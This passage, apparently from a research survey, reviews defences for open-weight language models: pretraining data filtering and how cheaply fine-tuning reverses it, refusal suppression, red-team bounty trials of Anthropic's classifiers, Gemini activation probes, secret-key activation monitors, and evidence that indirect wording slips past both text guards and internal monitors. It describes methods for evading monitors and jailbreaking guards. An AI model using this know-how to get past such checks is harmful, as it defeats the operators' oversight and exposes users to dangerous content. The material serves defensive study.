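An experiment on stock-market predictions found a less visible change. Original and altered versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model predicted whether each of 60 Warsaw-listed shares would rise or fall over the coming week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and collected 21,600 predictions, with the same prompt and serving software throughout. Models don't refuse to predict share prices, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of the alteration.

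The altered models were more optimistic, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also justified themselves at greater length and used fewer hedging words when asked to criticise their own answers. Gemma's stated confidence fell, while Qwen's rose. The researchers had preregistered only the prediction about optimism, so the other results are more tentative. No version showed any skill at picking shares.

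The sample covers two model families, one person's alterations and one market, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. The effect still matters to an operator who unknowingly downloads an altered model. A text guard that looks for harmful content isn't designed to flag optimism, so an insurer could use one to block every harmful answer from such a model and still get more optimistic assessments of its risks than the original model would have given.

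### Leaving the knowledge out

If suppressed knowledge is the weak point, a developer can try not to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

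The researchers tested the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology benchmark that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Three other models could answer 405 of its 1,273 questions from the answer options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones scored 34 to 35%; guessing would give 25%. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

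The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material. They did not run TAR because earlier studies had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and left models less fluent. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when they fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopaedia text, whereas the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

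Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its context. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking did not. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The other limit of filtering is that it does little to prevent harms that require willingness rather than rare knowledge, such as writing an abusive message or a fraudulent letter. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity. These were only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered models, and easier to corrupt with a series of examples in the prompt. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general dispositions. If so, filtering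 complements refusal training, because it protects against a few severe harms but not everyday ones.

Running ten thousand steps is also inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time if suitable data is available. In their own experiments on specialised biology models, they had the removed data, and restoring the largest model's lost performance cost about $80. O'Brien and colleagues had expected data to be the main obstacle, noting that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to build and that truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Filtering probably does stop people who have a graphics processor but no expertise, but a group that already has the documents would pay little to reverse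 it.

### The dispute over parameterisation

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the explanation for these results in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). They argue that the absence of information from a model does not guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow to put it back.

The argument is that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs, so any measure of the information in those outputs is the same for all of them. But fine-tuning acts on the weights, and it may progress quickly from one set and slowly from another. A guarantee based only on information must hold for every equivalent set, so it can't guarantee more resistance to fine-tuning than the least resistant set has.

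A toy model from the paper also shows that two releases can contain equally little information but differ completely in how easily they learn. The model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its output for an input *x* is *abx*. The developer wants to keep it from learning to output *x*, which it does when *ab* = 1. Releasing it with (*a*, *b*) = (0, 1) or with (0, 0) gives an output of zero for every input, so neither version reveals anything. An attacker then fine-tunes it on the squared error ½(*ab* − 1)<sup>2</sup> with a step size of 1. From (0, 1), the gradient is −1 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so a single step leads to (1, 1) and full recovery. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so the parameters never change.

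Rosati and colleagues then took the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote their weights in ways that left the outputs unchanged. They fine-tuned each version on multiple-choice questions in the format of the test, for 293 updates, and repeated this three times. These are the average scores:

| Model | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
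| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the weights let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues infer that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the model's weights are expressed.

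The mathematical point is sound, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The researchers sped up the filtered model and slowed down the unfiltered one, but did not try speeding up the unfiltered one. By their own reasoning, they should have compared the fastest version of each. If the unfiltered model can also be sped up, some or all of the gap could return.

The held-out scores are hard to interpret too. The test had only 100 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about five points, and the remaining difference between 54% and 60% could be nothing or substantial. The questions came from the full benchmark, including those that models can answer from the options alone. Practice on questions in the same format may have taught the filtered model how to take the test as well as some biology. The attack, 293 updates on questions, is also very different from 10,000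 steps on scientific text.

The paper's discussion section, more cautious than its introduction, says that the result limits what information removal can certify and that filtering may still slow an attack. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Whoever is right about the 6.9-billion-parameter models, a fine-tuning test that starts only from the released weights may overstate resistance, because an attacker can first rewrite those weights with little effort.

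*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with regularly training the model, during pretraining, to do worse on some of the removed documents. The experiment used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and let the attacker use whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. At one billion parameters, bringing the model up to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at about a billion. Using the best learning rate removes one reason an attack might look slower than it needs to be, though the attacks still started from the weights as trained. The barrier is low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

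### A monitor on an unaltered copy

A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still recognise them. *Minionese* (2026) summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which recognising harm and refusing depended on separate mechanisms, so a model could still register a request as harmful after an attack had suppressed the refusal. Kuo and colleagues found compatible results in an altered Llama model with one billion parameters. Its activations clearly separated harmful prompts from harmless ones before it began to answer, but drifted towards the harmless pattern once it was giving harmful answers. A monitor on such a model might work better on the prompt than on the answer.

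In a small demonstration in July 2026, an independent researcher avoided the question by running the monitor on a separate copy of the model. The researcher suppressed the refusal direction of Falcon3-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, while it ran. This raised the number of harmful prompts it complied with from 2 to 94 out of 100. A second, unaltered copy screened prompts before they reached the altered one. A check that needed little compute compared 36 of the second copy's activation values with a stored pattern and cleared most of the harmless traffic. For doubtful prompts, the second copy generated a verdict to block or pass. Together the two stages blocked 99 of the 100 harmful prompts and took about 60% less time than the original model had needed to write its refusals.

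The test was easy. Its prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and nobody tried to write prompts that would fool the monitor. The judge was a single language model whose verdicts nobody had compared with a human's. The near-perfect score therefore shows that the unaltered copy still separates obvious cases, but provides little evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker.

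The arrangement also has a narrow use. It needs memory for two models, and an operator who wants harmful answers can leave out the second. An operator who wants safe answers and has a trusted copy of the original could usually serve that copy instead. The arrangement makes most sense for someone with a reason to run a changed model, such as a hospital that has fine-tuned one on its own records and isn't sure how that affected the model's refusals. The hospital can keep the version it started from and run incoming requests through that version, with a monitor fitted to its activations.

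## Red-team trials of guard layers the attacker cannot switch off

The hospital's patients, like users of any well-run service, can only send text to the model. They can't change its weights or delete its monitor, so an attacker among them has to find wording that gets a harmful answer past every check. Companies search for such wording through *red-teaming*, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. A prompt or strategy that works is called a *jailbreak*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed red-teaming results, though for closed models.

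### Reading the answer with the prompt

Anthropic's older system had two text guards. One checked the prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it, without access to the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks exploited this split. The prompt and the answer could each look harmless to the guard that checked it, even though together they were plainly harmful.

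These attacks tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker gets less reliable technical help. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The loss varies a good deal between attacks, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find disguises that reduce capability less.

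Anthropic replaced the two guards with one *exchange classifier*, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model. It scores the prompt first, then scores the growing answer along with the prompt, in batches of tokens. This took no new training method, because the earlier prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, which used a smaller model to check answers.

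### What counted as a break

Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and asked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the trial. Language models wrote a grading checklist for each question based on the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. Anthropic counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

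Red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to the older system and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and their finders estimated that they took an average of 27 hours to discover. Against the exchange classifier, red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. Only one worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

### A cascade with a probe in front

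To save compute, Anthropic used two classifiers in sequence. The first, which needs less compute, reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the second, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't by itself block a customer's request, so Anthropic could set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in its internal test data. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this *cascade* used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, none of which worked on all eight questions.

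The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to process everything. In the final system, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. For a mid-sized open model, Anthropic estimates that a probe that uses activations from every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

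Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 50%. Anthropic instead averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and gives each averaged score *z<sub>t</sub>* a weight in training proportional to

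e<sup>*z<sub>t</sub>*</sup>.

A passage with a raw score of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe receives almost no penalty for classifying the opening paragraph as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

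*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

Anthropic keeps the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, for example, the combined score is 0.65. On a fixed collection of past attacks, the two together let fewer through than either did alone.

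The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's computation, so removing it leaves 23%. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the total to about an eighth of the cascade's. The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. The vulnerability did not work on every one of the eight questions.

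### How far the counts separate the systems

The table puts the four trials side by side. The 95% intervals treat the discoveries as independent events that occur at a steady rate.

| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of guards | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
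| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final system as the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. One more discovery would have doubled its rate to 0.0101, above the rates for both the exchange classifier and the cascade. Even the comparison with the older system is uncertain, because a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time if the two were equally easy to break. The corresponding figure for the exchange classifier is about 25%.

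The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A gap as large as the one between them and the older system would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but there is almost no evidence for ranking them against each other. The uncertainty is probably larger than it appears from these figures, because one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

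The systems also guarded different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system, Claude Opus 4 for the next two, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Better guidance should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, but the new questions may have been harder, so the net effect is unclear.

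The evidence for reduced compute is much stronger than the evidence for improved robustness. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its first published system in 2025, but the rebuilt version of that design used in these trials refused only 0.073%. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system. These rates are shares of all traffic, including any harmful requests that the guards correctly stopped, so they are not false-positive rates.

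### Attackers outside the bounty programme

Bounty participants never found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Anthropic says in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no such expert attempt on the final system. The bounty result is therefore evidence about how many people could break the guard and how quickly, but it doesn't show whether the guard can be broken.

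Automated tools have since improved. Anthropic built its own red-teaming system to find weaknesses before attackers do, and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all bounty participants, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as completed in October. But a well-funded group could presumably build a similar system, and a trial based on people's working hours may be a poor guide to how long a guard would withstand it.

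A self-hosted service has further disadvantages. Anthropic's red-teamers could not download the protected model, but users of an open-weight model can study its activations on their own computers. A small firm also lacks Anthropic's private classifiers and large collection of past attacks. Anthropic found that ordinary bugs in the software around a classifier can act as jailbreaks, however good the classifier is. An insurer would have much the same problem if it installed a strong guard but forgot to connect it to one of its chat applications.

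### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are harder to classify. The probes' only input was the activations that the prompt produced in a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of text that a deployed service would receive. Some of the long test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, with the harmful request somewhere among them.

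The table compares two probes. The first is a linear probe that averages over all tokens. The second, which the researchers selected for further work, computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

| Test prompts | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmful prompts missed* | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% |
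| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% |
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores hid almost every long attack. Relying on the highest scores can instead cause false alarms, because some harmless passage in a long prompt will nearly always score highly. One of the other designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues also solved the problem by training on long prompts, but this made training 22 times more expensive.

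The miss rates partly reflect how Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold. Because real attacks are rare, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator more concerned about missed attacks could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

The selected probe did worst on the rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, and the researchers checked that the result still drew a harmful answer. The probe missed 42% of these prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when instructed to judge the same text. Kramár and colleagues call this test adaptive red-teaming, but the rewriting model got no feedback from the probe. A person who could try again after each failure would probably do better, although the researchers had also tried a more elaborate method with repeated attempts and feedback and found it not significantly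 better than a single rewrite.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google still deployed probes in Gemini for its users because they cut costs. A combined system, in which the probe settles clear cases and Flash judges doubtful ones, made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone (though the error bars overlap) at about a fiftieth of the cost. A determined attacker can still get through, but many people who misuse a model won't try that hard.

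### A monitor with a secret key

In published studies, optimised inputs have produced harmful answers while evading activation monitors. The risk is greatest with open weights, because an ordinary probe relies on a pattern already present in the model, and an attacker who trains a probe on a downloaded copy is likely to find much the same pattern. The attacker can then practise on that copy for as long as they like without the operator seeing any failed attempts.

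Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, try to make such practice less useful. They borrow the cryptographic principle that security should depend on a secret key, not on hiding how the system works. They use the key to pick a random direction **w** in activation space, then fine-tune the model so that its activations **h** point towards **w** during harmful answers and away from it during harmless ones. The monitor measures this alignment by cosine similarity, *c* = cos(**h**, **w**), which SEAM applies to gradients. It averages *c* over the answer, giving more weight to later tokens, where harm tends to be more explicit, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. A second training term penalises changes to the model's word choices, so that the model otherwise behaves much as before.

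An attacker who knows the method but not the key has to use a different key to build a practice monitor. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so the attacker can learn almost nothing about the real monitor's direction from the practice monitor's.

Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with every monitor set to a false-positive rate of 1%. They ran an automated search for prompts that would produce harmful answers, first without a monitor to test them against and then with one. The table gives the share of harmful answers that the monitors did not flag.

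| Monitor | Without practice | With a practice monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | 68% | 37% |

As expected, practice helped attackers considerably against the ordinary probe. It made the watermark harder to evade, because prompts tuned to the wrong key were easier to catch than prompts tuned to no monitor. Aremu and colleagues stress that their method more than halves evasion compared with the other monitors, but an attacker could skip the practice and evade the watermark on 68% of harmful answers. If the attacker uses the better option against each monitor, the watermark's lead over the next best, Qwen3Guard, is 20 points.

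The test was also easier on the text guards than a real attack could be, because the practice monitor for both was a smaller version of Qwen3Guard. A real attacker could download the exact guard in use and practise against that, so the figures of 85% and 79% probably understate what practice could achieve.

Further tests suggest that the key matters. Aremu and colleagues took prompts that evaded one key and tried them against others, and between 24% and 59% of the harmful answers still went unflagged. They also tested 1,000 candidate prompts against four keys. Only 16 evaded all four, and six of those also evaded a fifth. With so few cases, the true rate of evading the fifth key could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 61%, so the experiment can't rule out that practising on several keys helps.

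The fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on other tasks. The largest drop across seven benchmarks was on a coding test, where the average score fell from 82.3% to 80.1%. The method can also use a separate direction for each rule an operator wants to enforce. In a test with 20 made-up confidential records, it correctly identified which record an answer had disclosed 80% of the time.

All these results are for an attacker who never learns whether the monitor raised an alarm. That assumption is realistic if the operator records alarms silently and reviews them later. It is much less realistic if the operator blocks answers, because the attacker learns something about the monitor from every blocked answer. Aremu and colleagues make no claims about attackers who can query the monitor in this way.

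### Who holds the key

A hospital could use this method to defend a model against outside users, such as patients. It would download a public model, fine-tune it with its own key, and keep both the key and the changed weights private. Patients could study the public model but not the fine-tuned version they use.

The key does not restrain the hospital itself. The monitor needs **w** to compute every score, so whoever runs the monitor has the secret. That person can also delete the monitor, or test prompts against it with the correct key until one passes. In the experiments, prompts selected for evading a given key evaded it every time, by construction. An intruder who copies the hospital's settings gets the same advantage. To change the key, the hospital would have to fine-tune the model again.

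A developer who wanted to protect every copy of an open-weight model would have to either publish the key with the weights, which would give it to attackers, or withhold it, which would leave honest operators unable to run the monitor. Even publishing only the fine-tuned weights is risky, because fine-tuning has encoded the secret direction in them.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

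A probe gives only a score, which does little to explain why a model did something. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a richer tool, developed at Anthropic, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction accurate. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, although they did become more informative as it went on.

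Anthropic now uses tools of this general kind as the basis for monitors in production, but Lindsey cautioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey wrote that the team considers them urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of what the models are doing.

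The caution is about tools meant chiefly to catch the model's own misbehaviour, so it doesn't apply directly to the probe that screens customers' requests for weapons information. Even so, Anthropic doesn't rely on that probe alone, and a text classifier also checks whatever the probe flags. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators for several popular open models, so a self-hosting operator could try one. An attacker could download the same translator and see what text it produces for their prompts.

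## Internal monitors and text filters compared on the same requests

An attacker can try to get past a text filter by rewording a request. But if the model can work out the disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations should contain some trace of the real meaning, which a monitor could detect. The *AI Security Leaderboard* uses roughly this reasoning to claim that internal monitors can often be harder to bypass. It recommends using text filters too, but warns that obfuscation and indirect phrasing can often defeat them.

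The leaderboard tests whole commercial models, so its results can't show which layer stopped an attack. A fair comparison has to test internal monitors and text guards on the same requests, with the same limit on false alarms. Several studies did this in 2026, and the internal monitors mostly did no better.

### Three wordings of each request

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, argues that a monitor helps only when it flags requests the model would otherwise answer.

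Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and used a language model to write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models, including the one that wrote the versions, checked that they asked for the same thing. Two human annotators also checked a sample of 100 requests. One judged that the versions matched in 97 cases, and the other in all 100. The annotators usually picked out the indirect version but often confused the other two, so the results for indirect wording are the most reliable.

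The protected model was Google's Gemma-4-31B. Karne sent it each version eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. An indirect request could be milder than the original and deserve an answer, so Karne graded the answers against the original request. For 344 requests, Gemma refused the blunt version but answered a softer one, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer in 297 of those cases.

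The four text guards were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model that reasons through a written policy before it gives a verdict. The three internal monitors were a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight most, and a method called Latent Guard. Latent Guard needs no training beyond averaging. It takes the mean activations **μ**<sub>+</sub> of 100 harmful prompts and **μ**<sub>−</sub> of 100 harmless ones, and scores a new request by

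cos(**h**, **μ**<sub>+</sub>) − cos(**h**, **μ**<sub>−</sub>),

averaged over several layers. All seven monitors read only the request. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

The table gives the results for indirect wording. *AUROC* is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is calculated from the rounded recall figures.

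| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, requests Gemma refused | Recall, requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 340 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 180 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 252 |
| Latent Guard (internal) | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 258 |
| Attention probe (internal) | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 265 |
| Linear probe (internal) | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 269 |
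| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 326 |

Suppose an insurer's chat service received 10,000 harmless requests and the 340 harmful ones that Gemma answers. Each monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, because Karne calibrated them all to the same false-alarm rate. Of the harmful requests, gpt-oss-safeguard would catch 187, the attention probe 75 and Llama Guard 3 only 14. The insurer's choice of text guard would matter more than the choice between monitoring text and monitoring activations. However, the probes need less computation, since the best text guard is a much larger model than the one it protects.

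The internal monitors would have looked better on a more conventional test. They caught a larger share of the refused requests than any text guard, and both probes had a higher AUROC than three of the four text guards. But AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic, and it fully counts detections of requests that the model would have refused.

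A looser threshold catches more harmful requests but raises more false alarms. If the insurer accepted 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, WildGuard would miss 39 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, down from 177. The attention probe would miss 93, down from 259. The ranking also depends on which harmless conversations are used to set the threshold. Qwen3Guard was slightly ahead of Latent Guard with WildChat, but with a second collection of chats it missed 330 of the 344 requests, while Latent Guard missed 283. Karne repeated the text-guard tests with Qwen3-32B as the protected model and found the same pattern, but the results for internal monitors come from Gemma alone.

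### Explicit wording as a sign of harm

Karne's explanation is that the model and its monitors both use explicit wording as a shortcut for recognizing harm. When the wording is less explicit, the model is more likely to answer and the monitors are less likely to raise an alarm.

The activations are consistent with this explanation. Karne measured how far each request lay along the direction that Latent Guard uses, in standard deviations of the harmless prompts' scores. Latent Guard's alarm threshold was 2.1. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the score fell by 3.8 from the blunt version to the softer one. The intent was unchanged, but the signal that an internal monitor is meant to detect had largely disappeared.

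Qwen3Guard is a language model, so Karne could look for the shortcut inside it. Karne computed the average difference in the guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it while the guard processed other indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the share flagged rose from 26% to 91% with half the difference added and to 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had no effect. A difference computed only from harmless requests, and so unrelated to harm, still raised the share to 96%.

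This is good evidence that bluntness alone can trigger that guard. It doesn't establish that the same mechanism explains every monitor's misses, and Karne calls the result consistent with that explanation but not proof. Refused and answered requests also differ in subject, so severity might account for part of the gap. But when Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm, the text guards together still caught more of the refused ones in every group.

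### Adding a second monitor

Operators often run several monitors in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. If two monitors miss shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the harmful requests, the share that both miss is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out. Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if they miss requests independently, and then only the product remains.

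In Karne's test, WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests (51.5%) and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 (44.5%). If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.515 × 0.445 = 22.9% of the requests, or about 79. They both missed 108, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between their misses. No other pair had fewer shared misses.

At the same false-alarm rate, running WildGuard alongside gpt-oss-safeguard reduced misses by only eight. Together the two guards missed 108 requests and flagged 1.8% of harmless ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. Its 153 misses were measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which the pair exceeded because the two guards raise different false alarms. The difference of eight may be noise, since between 17% and 25% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts changed from one run to the next, and the paper gives its misses at the 1% setting as 153 in one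 place and 162 in another.

To use both guards without adding false alarms, an operator has to set each one to flag fewer requests. With their combined false-alarm rate held to 1%, the pair missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. Overlap between the guards' misses explains only part of this, because 149 requests would still have got through at those thresholds if the misses had been independent. Averaging the two guards' scores reduced the misses to 133, but none of the other 20 pairs beat its best single guard this way. When all seven monitors shared the 1% allowance, 184 requests got through.

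These tests did not include attacks on the monitors. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often safeguards failed on the same requests under attack, using seven safeguards around two older open models. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. To account for this, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model and measured how often both runs succeeded on the same requests. No pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than those two runs did. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment couldn't show that the overlap came from the way they worked.

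The same experiment gives little support to the idea that monitors of a model's internals are harder to fool than text filters. A text guard cut attack success on the less protected model from 74% to 3%, or to 19% under another kind of attack. A linear probe that separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 blocked none of the attack prompts. The text guard had an advantage, though, because it checked the model's answers as well as the prompts.

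### The model's own refusal as a rival detector

A monitor that reads a model's internal state should at least catch more harmful prompts than the model refuses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this in October on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They treated each model's refusals as the output of a detector and set each monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. The prompts were hard to classify because the harmful ones included misspelled, persuasive and jailbreak-style versions of known requests, and the harmless ones included innocent instructions with alarming words. The models refused a median of 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

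The study covered 38 ways of reading activations, at two positions in the text. One is the last token of the user's message, when the model has just read the whole request. The other is the last token before the reply, when the activations also carry the model's decision about how to respond. Mishra and colleagues compared these with classifiers that never see the model's activations. One counts words and word pairs. Others use *embeddings*, numerical summaries of a text from a small general-purpose model. These are the median shares of harmful prompts caught:

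| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Embedding classifier, linear | 33% |
| Embedding classifier, small neural network | 35% |
| Probe with a small neural network, end of the request | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

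Probes applied at the end of the request did about as well as embedding classifiers trained on the same examples. The probes' one clear advantage was in ranking requests wrapped in persuasive arguments. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, the linear probe ranked these better than the linear embedding classifier did in all 15 models.

Latent Guard did best just before the reply, but Mishra and colleagues show that it was largely copying the model's decision. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π<sub>A</sub> be the chance that A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and define π<sub>B</sub> in the same way. They then computed

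Π = π<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub> − 1.

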